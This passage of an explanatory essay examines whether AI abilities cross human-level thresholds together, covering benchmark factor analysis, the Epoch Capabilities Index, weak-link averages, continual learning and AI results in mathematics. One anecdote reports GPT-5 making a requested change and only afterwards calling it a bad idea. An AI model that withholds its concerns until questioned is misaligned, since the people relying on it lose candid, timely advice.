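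Another 2026 study, *Lying Is Just a Phase*, suggests the opposite. It measures the "effective" number of dimensions in benchmark scores, which is 1 if a single factor explains all the variation and equals the number of benchmarks if no factor dominates. This number falls from 1.38 in one group of models to 1.22 in a more advanced group and 1.15 at the frontier, so abilities seem to become more closely linked as models grow. But the frontier group has only three models, and for Krakauer's five benchmarks the same measure rises from 1.19 to 1.62 between the two middle periods.

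Neither trend is established. Zhu's sample is larger than any of these groups of recent models and dates from nearly two years after o1, and one dimension still dominates it. The benchmarks differ, so this result can't be compared directly with Krakauer's 92%, but there is clearly still a common factor.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Anyone who wants to follow AI for longer than a few years runs out of test. The best MMLU scores in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) went from 44% in 2020 to 86% in 2023 and 92% in late 2024, which is above the estimated level of human experts, and the benchmark then stopped distinguishing between strong models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by linking many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that the score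 of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and α<sub>b</sub> determines how steeply scores climb. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α<sub>b</sub> is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%.

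A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. No model needs to have been tested on every benchmark. If some models were tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their results show how much harder the new one is. A model tested only on the old benchmark can then go on the same scale as a model tested only on the new one. Epoch AI publishes the results, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

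Because the method assumes a single dimension, the evidence for one is how well the index fits the data, not that an index can be built. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, its predictions account for 71% of the variation on average. The index also correlates with a measure from outside its data, the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

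The distances on the scale are less reliable than the order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of each step depends on the S-shaped curve Epoch AI chose, and that other curves could fit the scores about as well. A jump from 140 to 150 is not necessarily the same improvement as one from 130 to 140.

### What remains after the common factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explains about half of the variance, well below Krakauer's 90%. Epoch's benchmarks are more varied, including tests of vision and computer use, which may account for some of the difference. The second component is borderline statistically significant, and the rest look like noise.

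Models that score high on the second component are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The gap may have narrowed since. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), two recent versions, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, had mathematics scores within a point of their general index scores.

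Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the strong first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but abilities that nobody is paying for rise only in the deep world. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, and the heavy spending on specialized training data somewhat stronger evidence.

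### Correlated scores and equal levels

Suppose AI scores 60, 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics in four successive years, and 30, 40, 50 and 60 in planning. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all the variance. Yet planning reaches 60, or any other score, three years after mathematics does.

Factor analysis can't detect the delay because it first standardizes each column of scores. Subtracting the column's average removes the 30-point gap, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any difference in pace. If planning had risen by only 5 points a year, its correlation with mathematics would still be perfect, but planning would reach 60 six years after mathematics and 90 nine years after.

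Weak correlations between test scores are also not evidence that thresholds lie far apart. If models' scores on two tests varied randomly between 95 and 99, the correlation would be close to zero even though every model had passed a threshold of 90 on both.

In actual AI systems, too, abilities tend to rise together but remain at different levels. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average model answered 65% of the US history questions correctly but only 18% of the school word problems, though models that did better on one test tended to do better on the other (a correlation of 0.67). *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each of several AI systems and finds that better systems are stronger overall but have much the same relative strengths and weaknesses as the others. Language and general knowledge are among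 the strongest abilities in nearly all of them, and planning and instrumental reasoning are among the weakest.

The formula behind the ECI makes the point more sharply, because it describes a world in which one number really does determine every score. Benchmarks in that world still differ in difficulty. If capability rises by v units a year, two benchmarks with the same slope reach any given score

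(D<sub>2</sub> − D<sub>1</sub>) / v years apart.

Ho and colleagues estimate that v is about 0.55 units a year for the best models. At that pace, if one benchmark is 1.1 units harder than another, models reach the same score on it two years later. So even if one general ability determined every score, AI would pass the thresholds one after another, as in the earlier ten-task example.

The index's difficulty ratings also reflect how hard tasks are for AI systems, not people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as jagged, or uneven across tasks, so no single ECI value corresponds to human level on every test.

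The index also doesn't show whether mathematics is improving faster than other fields. Epoch AI calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering, but its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method forces both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A chart of them over several years will therefore show the fields advancing together whether or not they did.

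### Why scores might correlate anyway

Much of the correlation between AI systems' abilities comes from improvement over time. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), estimated capability has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. Any two things that rise over the same years will correlate, even if nothing else connects them. The heights of a brother and sister, measured every birthday, correlate almost perfectly, though one may reach 150 centimetres years before the other. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between its benchmarks and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations.

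Researchers can remove the trend by measuring how far each model scores above or below what its release date would predict. In Krakauer's data, this reduces the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stays positive. Zhu, whose percentages refer only to the variance that the benchmarks share, finds a drop from 75% to 60%, though the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 points. Even after this adjustment, a model that is ahead of its time in one subject tends to be ahead in others, which the passage of time can't explain.

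Language models learn from largely overlapping collections of text, and their developers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Krakauer points out that both practices could produce positive correlations between abilities without any shared mechanism inside the models. This does little to weaken the case that thresholds will coincide for tested abilities, since those would keep rising together for as long as developers kept paying for this work. But it gives little reason to expect the same of abilities outside the training data and the benchmarks.

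Tests that have become too easy also hide whatever differences remain between models, including any that matter for work harder than the test. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) finds a correlation of 0.72 across 34 models between scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, and GPQA Diamond, a science test. The five models that score highest on the programming test are within 1.3 points of one another there, but their science scores span 9.1 points.

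The omission of untested abilities is probably the most serious problem. An analysis can only include abilities that have benchmarks, and benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that separate current models. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance and can't correlate with anything, so a researcher would have to drop the test. The common factor therefore summarizes only abilities on which AI has already made uneven progress. It leaves out any ability on which AI has made none, even though one such ability would keep AI from meeting a definition of AGI that requires every task.

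### Can forecasters predict the later crossing?

Someone who believes in the common factor can accept nearly all of this and still reply that the factor is useful for forecasting. If planning always trails mathematics by 30 points, and both rise by 10 points a year, then a forecaster who sees mathematics pass the mark in 2027 can expect planning to pass it in 2030. For most practical purposes, knowing the length of the delay is nearly as useful as having both abilities pass the mark together.

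This reply is strong for abilities that benchmarks already measure. When Zhu predicted benchmarks of professional work from an average of the others, the typical error was a little under half a standard deviation. Prediction would still be possible if the factor weakened. If the first component explains a share s of the variance, the typical error in reconstructing a standardized score from it is about √(1 − s). Krakauer's drop from 92% to 77% would then raise the error from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations, making predictions noticeably less accurate but still far better than guesses.

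The delay has to stay stable, though, and there are signs that it may not. Amin estimates that across successive Google models, each extra point in programming came with 1.15 extra points in science, compared with 0.23 for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both estimates come from a handful of releases. If they are roughly right, the delay between two thresholds depends on which company reaches them and which abilities it chooses to train.

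Ho and colleagues find that progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If every ability sped up, the delay between the two benchmarks 1.1 units apart would have fallen from about three years to a year and a half. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. In that case, the delays between those tasks and mathematics would have grown even as the index showed faster overall progress.

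Predictions are also least reliable for the abilities that lag furthest behind. To place a benchmark on the scale, Ho and colleagues need models that do reasonably well on it, and they suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because so few models do well on them. When all models score close to zero on a test, the data fit a wide range of difficulties, so a forecaster can say much less about it than about a test on which the best models already score 40%. At 0.55 units of progress a year, each extra unit of difficulty adds almost two years to the forecast.

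## How much does one weak ability hold back the rest?

Under a definition that allows no exceptions, such as Legg's minimal AGI, a single weak ability disqualifies an AI, however high its average score. In practice, how much the weakest ability matters depends on the job. A chatbot that can't keep a beat could still be an excellent tax adviser, but one that forgot every client overnight would struggle.

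### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by applying factor analysis to a century of human test results. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and split long-term memory into storing information and retrieving it. On their scale, a total score of 100 means AGI.

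| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, though most people would find the memory tests much easier. In one, the AI has to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. In another, it has to format a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 can't do either because its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed after training. Its 3 points for speed are for reading, writing and arithmetic, and it gets none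 for the other seven speed tests, which include reaction times and moving a mouse pointer.

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that pace it would reach 100 in early 2029. But memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. If the other seven abilities each rose to 10 and these three stayed where they were, the total would be 77.

Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, expects faster progress on the weak abilities than that. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives his estimate of a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. But a score above 95 is easier to reach than AGI as defined, because a model could get there with full marks on nine abilities and just over half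 marks on memory storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage, and that this "amnesia" would severely limit it, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose reporting no total. They would give the same tests to an AI and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, and report what share of the people the AI beat on each of ten faculties. They think an AI that scores below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks.

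In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for the models of 2026. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that lets it work as an agent. He doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. Results from other tests can't simply replace these scores. The AGI Society collected results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and noted that the model had never been directly tested on some proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

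### Averages that penalize weak abilities

Adding up ten scores treats them as interchangeable, so ten extra points for mathematics make up for ten missing points for memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and proposes a family of averages called generalized means. For n scores s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub>, the generalized mean is

M<sub>p</sub> = [(s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n]<sup>1/p</sup>.

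The exponent p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the n scores.

Suppose an AI scores 100 on nine abilities and 1 on the tenth. Four correct summaries of these scores give different results. The arithmetic mean is 901/10, or 90.1. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product, 10<sup>18</sup>, or 63.1. The harmonic mean (p = −1) is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals, which is 10/1.09, or 9.2. The minimum is 1.

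Fourati applied these averages to the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. He used a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the current figure. His own measure, in the last row, is the average of M<sub>p</sub> over all p from −1 to 1.

| Average | Nine scores of 100 and one of 1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 90.1 | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 82.8 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 63.1 | 0 | 16 |
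| p = −0.5 | 27.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 9.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure | 56 | 7 | 24 |

On this measure, GPT-5 is about a quarter of the way to AGI, while the arithmetic mean puts it more than halfway. Fourati also imagines a successor that differs only in scoring 30 out of 100 for memory storage. That change would raise the arithmetic mean by only 3 points, but it would raise the score on Fourati's measure from 24 to about 55.

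GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends on the number Fourati substitutes for zero. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so the product of its scores is zero and the true geometric mean is 0. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, one millionth of full marks, which gives 16. A number a hundred times higher would give 25, and one a hundred times lower would give 10.

Fourati's combined measure is less sensitive to the floor, but it is still too sensitive to small changes near zero. An AI with nine scores of 100 and a zero for memory gets about 38. If the zero becomes a 1, the AI gets 56. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to detect that change, and no user would notice it, yet it raises the combined score by 18 points.

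Strict averages also depend on how finely the researcher divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 60 out of 100 for auditory processing, which includes full marks for recognizing speech and zero for rhythm. When Fourati took the geometric mean within each ability as well, auditory processing, visual processing and speed all fell to nearly zero. A longer list of abilities contains more zeros, so a researcher could bring almost any system's score close to zero by splitting its abilities finely enough.

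Versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Fourati notes, in support of his measure, that these scores are closer to the 24 it gives GPT-5 than to the arithmetic mean of 58. This is weak support because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard the puzzles are, and GPT-5's score on a slightly easier set could have matched the arithmetic mean.

Still, Fourati is right that the arithmetic mean is a poor guide to whether an AI has met a broad definition. But his alternatives can't settle the right value of p, because it varies with the kind of work. For a quiz team, p is high because the others can make up for a member who knows nothing about sport. For surgery, p is close to minus infinity, since a superb knowledge of anatomy can't make up for fainting at the sight of blood.

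### Bottlenecks and weak links at work

Suppose an AI instantly does 90% of a job that used to take a person ten hours. The person still needs an hour for the rest, so the job gets done at most ten times as fast. In general, if AI does a fraction f of the work k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k).

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that AI can't do limits how much AI can speed up the whole job. If AI does 90% of a job ten times as fast as a person, and a person does the rest at the usual speed, the job speeds up only about fivefold. If AI does that 90% instantly, the job speeds up tenfold, and making the AI faster doesn't help. Extending the AI to 99% of the job would bring another tenfold gain.

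An AI with one weak ability may still need a person in the job but make that person ten times as productive. That could transform an industry without meeting a definition that requires AI to replace the worker. In AI research, the tasks AI can't do also limit how much it can speed up the work overall.

Amdahl's law assumes that someone else does the missing part well. If nobody does, quality suffers. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 in his O-ring theory, which he named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks, and q<sub>i</sub> is the share of the product's value that survives the work done on task i. The value of the finished product is proportional to

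q<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub> × … × q<sub>n</sub>.

Because the terms multiply, doing one task brilliantly can't make up for ruining another. Each q can also represent the chance that a step succeeds. If an AI is 95% reliable at each of twenty steps, and failures are independent, all twenty succeed only 36% of the time. At 99% reliability, they succeed 82% of the time. To complete all twenty 90% of the time, the AI needs to be about 99.5% reliable at each step.

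Now suppose the AI is 99% reliable at nineteen steps but only 50% reliable at the last. It completes the sequence 41% of the time. Improving the nineteen steps to 99.9% would raise this to 49%, while improving the last to 90% would raise it to 74%. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to work on an AI's weakest ability, if they know how. The incentive grows as the other abilities improve. If the nineteen steps were only 95% reliable, the same improvement to the last step would add 15 percentage points instead of 33.

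Charles Jones, another economist, used a less extreme version in a 2011 paper on why some countries are so much poorer than others. A textile factory needs electricity, machinery, transport and trained workers, and a serious shortage of any one of them cuts output sharply, though not always to zero. Economists often describe such production with the same generalized mean that Fourati uses. Its exponent, p, determines how easily one input can replace another. The elasticity of substitution, which measures this, is 1/(1 − p), so it is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum. Inputs are weak links when the elasticity is below 1, which means p is negative. Jones also pointed out that if a chain has several weak links, strengthening one or two of them may achieve little.

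### People, tools and second attempts

The AI in these calculations works alone and gets one try at each step. In practice, people can help it and let it try again.

Checking makes a large difference to reliability. If an AI succeeds at a step with probability r, a checker catches a share c of the failures, and the AI gets one more try whenever the checker catches one, the chance of success at that step is

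r + (1 − r)cr.

Suppose an AI succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and can retry a step once if a checker detects that it failed. With a perfect checker, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes all twenty steps of a task 95% of the time instead of 36%. With a checker that catches only half of the failures, it completes them 59% of the time. This calculation assumes that the second try has the same chance of success as the first. That is reasonable for careless slips, but an AI that lacks the ability a step requires will fail however many times it tries.

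A person may also have to do the checking. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Anthropic's newest model to turn a notoriously hard literature course into an enjoyable website. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game. The AI fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick complained, but it hadn't detected the problems itself.

A little human work can sometimes fill a gap in an AI's abilities. Mollick also told the model to start a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It came up with a plausible newsletter for equipment salespeople. He stopped before launching it, partly because he doubted the AI could run the sales and marketing alone, but he suspected the business could work with a few hours of human help a week. That is an untested guess by a professor of entrepreneurship. If he is right, the AI is close to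 useful as a business partner but still misses any threshold that requires it to work unaided.

Tools can also fill gaps, as they have for short-term memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which an AI has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. When GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, its best score was 62.7%. When the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, its best score was 99.9%. At the lowest nonzero setting for reasoning effort, the same change raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%. The model was the same in each comparison, so most of the shortfall came from how it kept track of earlier work rather than from weak reasoning.

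Researchers disagree about whether such help should count towards a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". Their main example is a huge context window (the text a model can take into account at once), which they argue is expensive and doesn't work for tasks that take days or weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what users get and because developers increasingly don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit this awkwardly implies that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

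Burnell and colleagues have the better argument for thresholds about work, since an employer doesn't care which part of a system remembers a client's name. Todd adds that a capable agent doesn't exist until someone has built the software that turns a model into one, a condition often forgotten by people who believe models already have the raw intelligence.

### Long-term learning as a shared gap

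Memory storage gets more attention from researchers than any other weak ability in the table. They usually call it continual learning, which means getting better at things over weeks and months from experience. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to people with a form of amnesia. The models have a vast store of knowledge from training and a large working memory for the current conversation, but they have no way to move anything from working memory into that store.

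Khoja and Hiscott went through GPT-5's gaps one at a time and concluded that ordinary research and engineering could probably close all of them except continual learning. They think that one needs a breakthrough, perhaps about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considered continual learning even more important in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Developers were paying for special training in skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

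If many thresholds require continual learning, then a single advance could complete several of them at once. Let a be the year in which an AI has everything else that a threshold requires, and m the year in which it can learn over months. It meets the threshold in whichever year is later:

T = max(a, m).

The years in this table are invented, and so is the assumption about which thresholds require continual learning.

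| Threshold | Everything else is ready (a) | Needs continual learning? | Met if m = 3 | Met if m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman mathematics | Year 1 | No | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| Automated Coder | Year 2 | Yes | Year 3 | Year 8 |
| OpenAI's charter definition of AGI | Year 4 | Yes | Year 4 | Year 8 |
| Minimal AGI | Year 7 | Yes | Year 7 | Year 8 |

If continual learning arrives in year 3, AI meets the last three thresholds over four years. If it arrives in year 8, AI meets all three in the same year. Superhuman mathematics arrives in year 1 in both cases. The last three thresholds coincide only if continual learning, which they all require, is the last ability to arrive, so a long delay in solving it would make a sudden, broad jump more likely.

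People in the field disagree about how long the delay will be. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports a prediction that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Continual Learning*, an essay on the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that nobody can forecast when that will happen, because an ability stuck at zero provides no trend to extrapolate. The lack of a trend is a good reason for wide error bars, but people can still make rough forecasts from other evidence, such as how many researchers are working on a problem and whether their early methods work.

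The advance might also be gradual. *When Memories Get Good* suggests that an AI could behave as if it were learning on the job without any change to its weights, if it had a long context window, good summaries of its past work and detailed documentation. A worker who reads and writes 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) a day would get through 15 million in 500 days, so a window of that size could in principle hold well over a year of experience. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this probably wouldn't be equivalent, because a model probably uses its context to recombine ideas it already has, and forming truly new ones may require changes to its weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, similarly think that the field has focused too much on managing context and preventing forgetting, when the goal is to become more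 competent as the world changes.

If memory does improve gradually, the thresholds spread out again, because some require more of it than others. An AI might be able to take over a programming project once it can learn over a few weeks, but need a year or more of experience to run a department. If the period over which AI could learn doubled every four months, going from a week to a year would take nearly two years.

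"Learning" may also refer to several abilities. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* makes this point about learning from few examples. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours, spot the rule in a puzzle from two examples and pick up the routines of a new job, and it isn't obvious these are the same skill. GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar games shows that AI can have one of these abilities while still losing most of what it learns between sessions. A breakthrough in memory might therefore be enough for AI to reach the Automated Coder threshold while minimal AGI is still years away.

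AI may have other gaps that nobody has managed to test. Todd guesses that even a score of 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities will be hard to benchmark. *A Bad Definition of AGI* gives a possible example, in which GPT-5 made a change it was asked to make, then said the change was a bad idea when asked about it afterwards. A good professional would have said so before making the change. Better memory might not fix this, and if it doesn't, AI could learn on the job for months and still need a supervisor.

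## How did AI become superhuman in mathematics, and did other abilities follow?

Mathematics is the first large academic field in which AI has overtaken the best people, so it tests whether the thresholds coincide. If they do, an AI that outdoes every mathematician should also be an expert at most other mental work, or soon become one. "Superhuman" here means better than any person at proving or disproving statements that someone has already written down. Mathematicians also decide which statements are worth proving, and nobody has a good way to score that.

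### From school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

Every July the International Mathematical Olympiad sets six hard problems for some of the world's best secondary-school students. In 2024 two Google DeepMind programs built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six between them and finished one point short of a gold medal. In 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), several AI models solved five. In July 2026 Agence France-Presse reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had perfect scores on that year's problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.

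Contest problems have known answers, so it wasn't obvious that AI would get as far with open ones. In an interview for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt called olympiad gold a good baseline for what AI could do at the time. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the first well-known research result to May 2026, ten months after the 2025 olympiad. That month, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

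AI settled a question that had defeated professional mathematicians since 1946. Two months later, a system was first known to have solved all six problems in the olympiad, a contest for teenagers. People learning mathematics would normally reach these milestones in the opposite order. However, different companies built the systems, and the olympiad takes place only once a year, so OpenAI's model might have managed a perfect score in May.

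In June, 30 mathematicians gathered at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten problems (Johnson, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). Together, four AI systems received passing grades on seven of them. At the end of July, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems its model had tried without success. In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow don't always have smooth solutions.

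OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, did include a failure rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372. The model completely solved 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%, so it completely solved about 6% of the problems it tried. No mathematician has come near that across so many areas, so an AI can be superhuman at open problems and still fail at most of them.

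The most striking result in that release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, which are all exactly 1/2 if the Riemann hypothesis is true. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. If θ is the upper limit on the real parts, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by at most roughly x<sup>θ</sup>. For x = 10<sup>16</sup>, the maximum error is about 10<sup>14</sup> with a limit of 7/8 and about 10<sup>8</sup> under the Riemann hypothesis.

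Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had produced with the company's Claude models. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had estimated a 10% chance that any more of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year.

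Two other results from the same weeks show the range of subjects. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) recounts that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement in theoretical computer science. It concerns two formulas that look almost the same. A 2×2 table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has the determinant ad − bc and the permanent ad + bc. For large tables, a computer can compute the determinant quickly despite the minus signs. The proof shows that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent quickly.

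Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta*'s comparison that Alpöge guided Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do alone, though they are less famous than the Riemann proof, which is evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together.

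Famous successes can also misrepresent a whole field. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The count is also some evidence against the suspicion that AI mainly looks for counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. They also make up about a fifth of the October release (78 of 372).

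*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the research group METR, called the rate at which people solve problems on existing lists a crude measure of progress. For example, 111 problems on the list left by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months before September 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list. A burst of progress on such a list may just mean that someone has caught up with the literature. That can't explain progress on the Riemann hypothesis or Navier–Stokes, whose status every mathematician knew.

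### How long did AI spend in the human range?

The table below compares mathematics with the earlier estimates for chess, Go and image labelling from AI Impacts (2020). It also includes the video game StarCraft, based on AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). The mathematics rows are rough estimates from the events described here.

| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
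| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 21 |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |
| Mathematics, language models only | School word problems | Famous open problems | About 5 |
| Mathematics, programs of any kind | First-year calculus | Famous open problems | About 65 |

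The two figures for mathematics differ because they have different starting points. Leech and colleagues recall that five years ago all AI systems struggled with simple school word problems. But in 1961 SAINT, a program by the computer scientist James Slagle, could already solve most of the integrals on a first-year calculus exam. If we count from SAINT, mathematics took longer than chess.

The five-year figure is better for comparing AI with people, because SAINT could only integrate. It was never at the level of a first-year student in mathematics as a whole, whereas early chess programs played complete games of chess. Progress was fastest at the end, when AI went from the standard of the best secondary-school students in July 2025 to results beyond those of the best professionals in November 2026, 16 months later.

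That supports the premise that the human range is short, at least near the top of mathematics. It is weaker evidence about fields where companies have put in less effort, because progress in mathematics was unusually fast.

### Why did mathematics move early?

Mathematics was once one of the weaker abilities of language models. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi recalls that it was strangely hard for them, and the low scores on school word problems in Ilić and Gignac's data support this. The usual explanation for the improvement is that computers can check mathematical answers.

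Being able to check answers helps first in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and the developers adjust the model to make whatever led to right answers more likely. This works best when marking is fast and hard to fool. A program can mark a million answers to an equation overnight.

Checking also helps when the model is at work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

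1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

A model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand tries has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 tries. With a reliable checker, the developers can then identify the valid proof. Without one, they would have to pick an attempt at random, and their chance of getting a valid proof would still be one in a thousand. A model that succeeds this rarely is therefore useful in mathematics but nearly worthless where nobody can recognize a good answer.

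Developers can also produce math practice problems in bulk. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by having it prove or disprove millions of statements, many of which another program had translated from ordinary mathematical language. Mistranslations didn't matter much, because AlphaProof could still practice by disproving a false statement. Developers have no similar supply of realistic merger negotiations with known outcomes.

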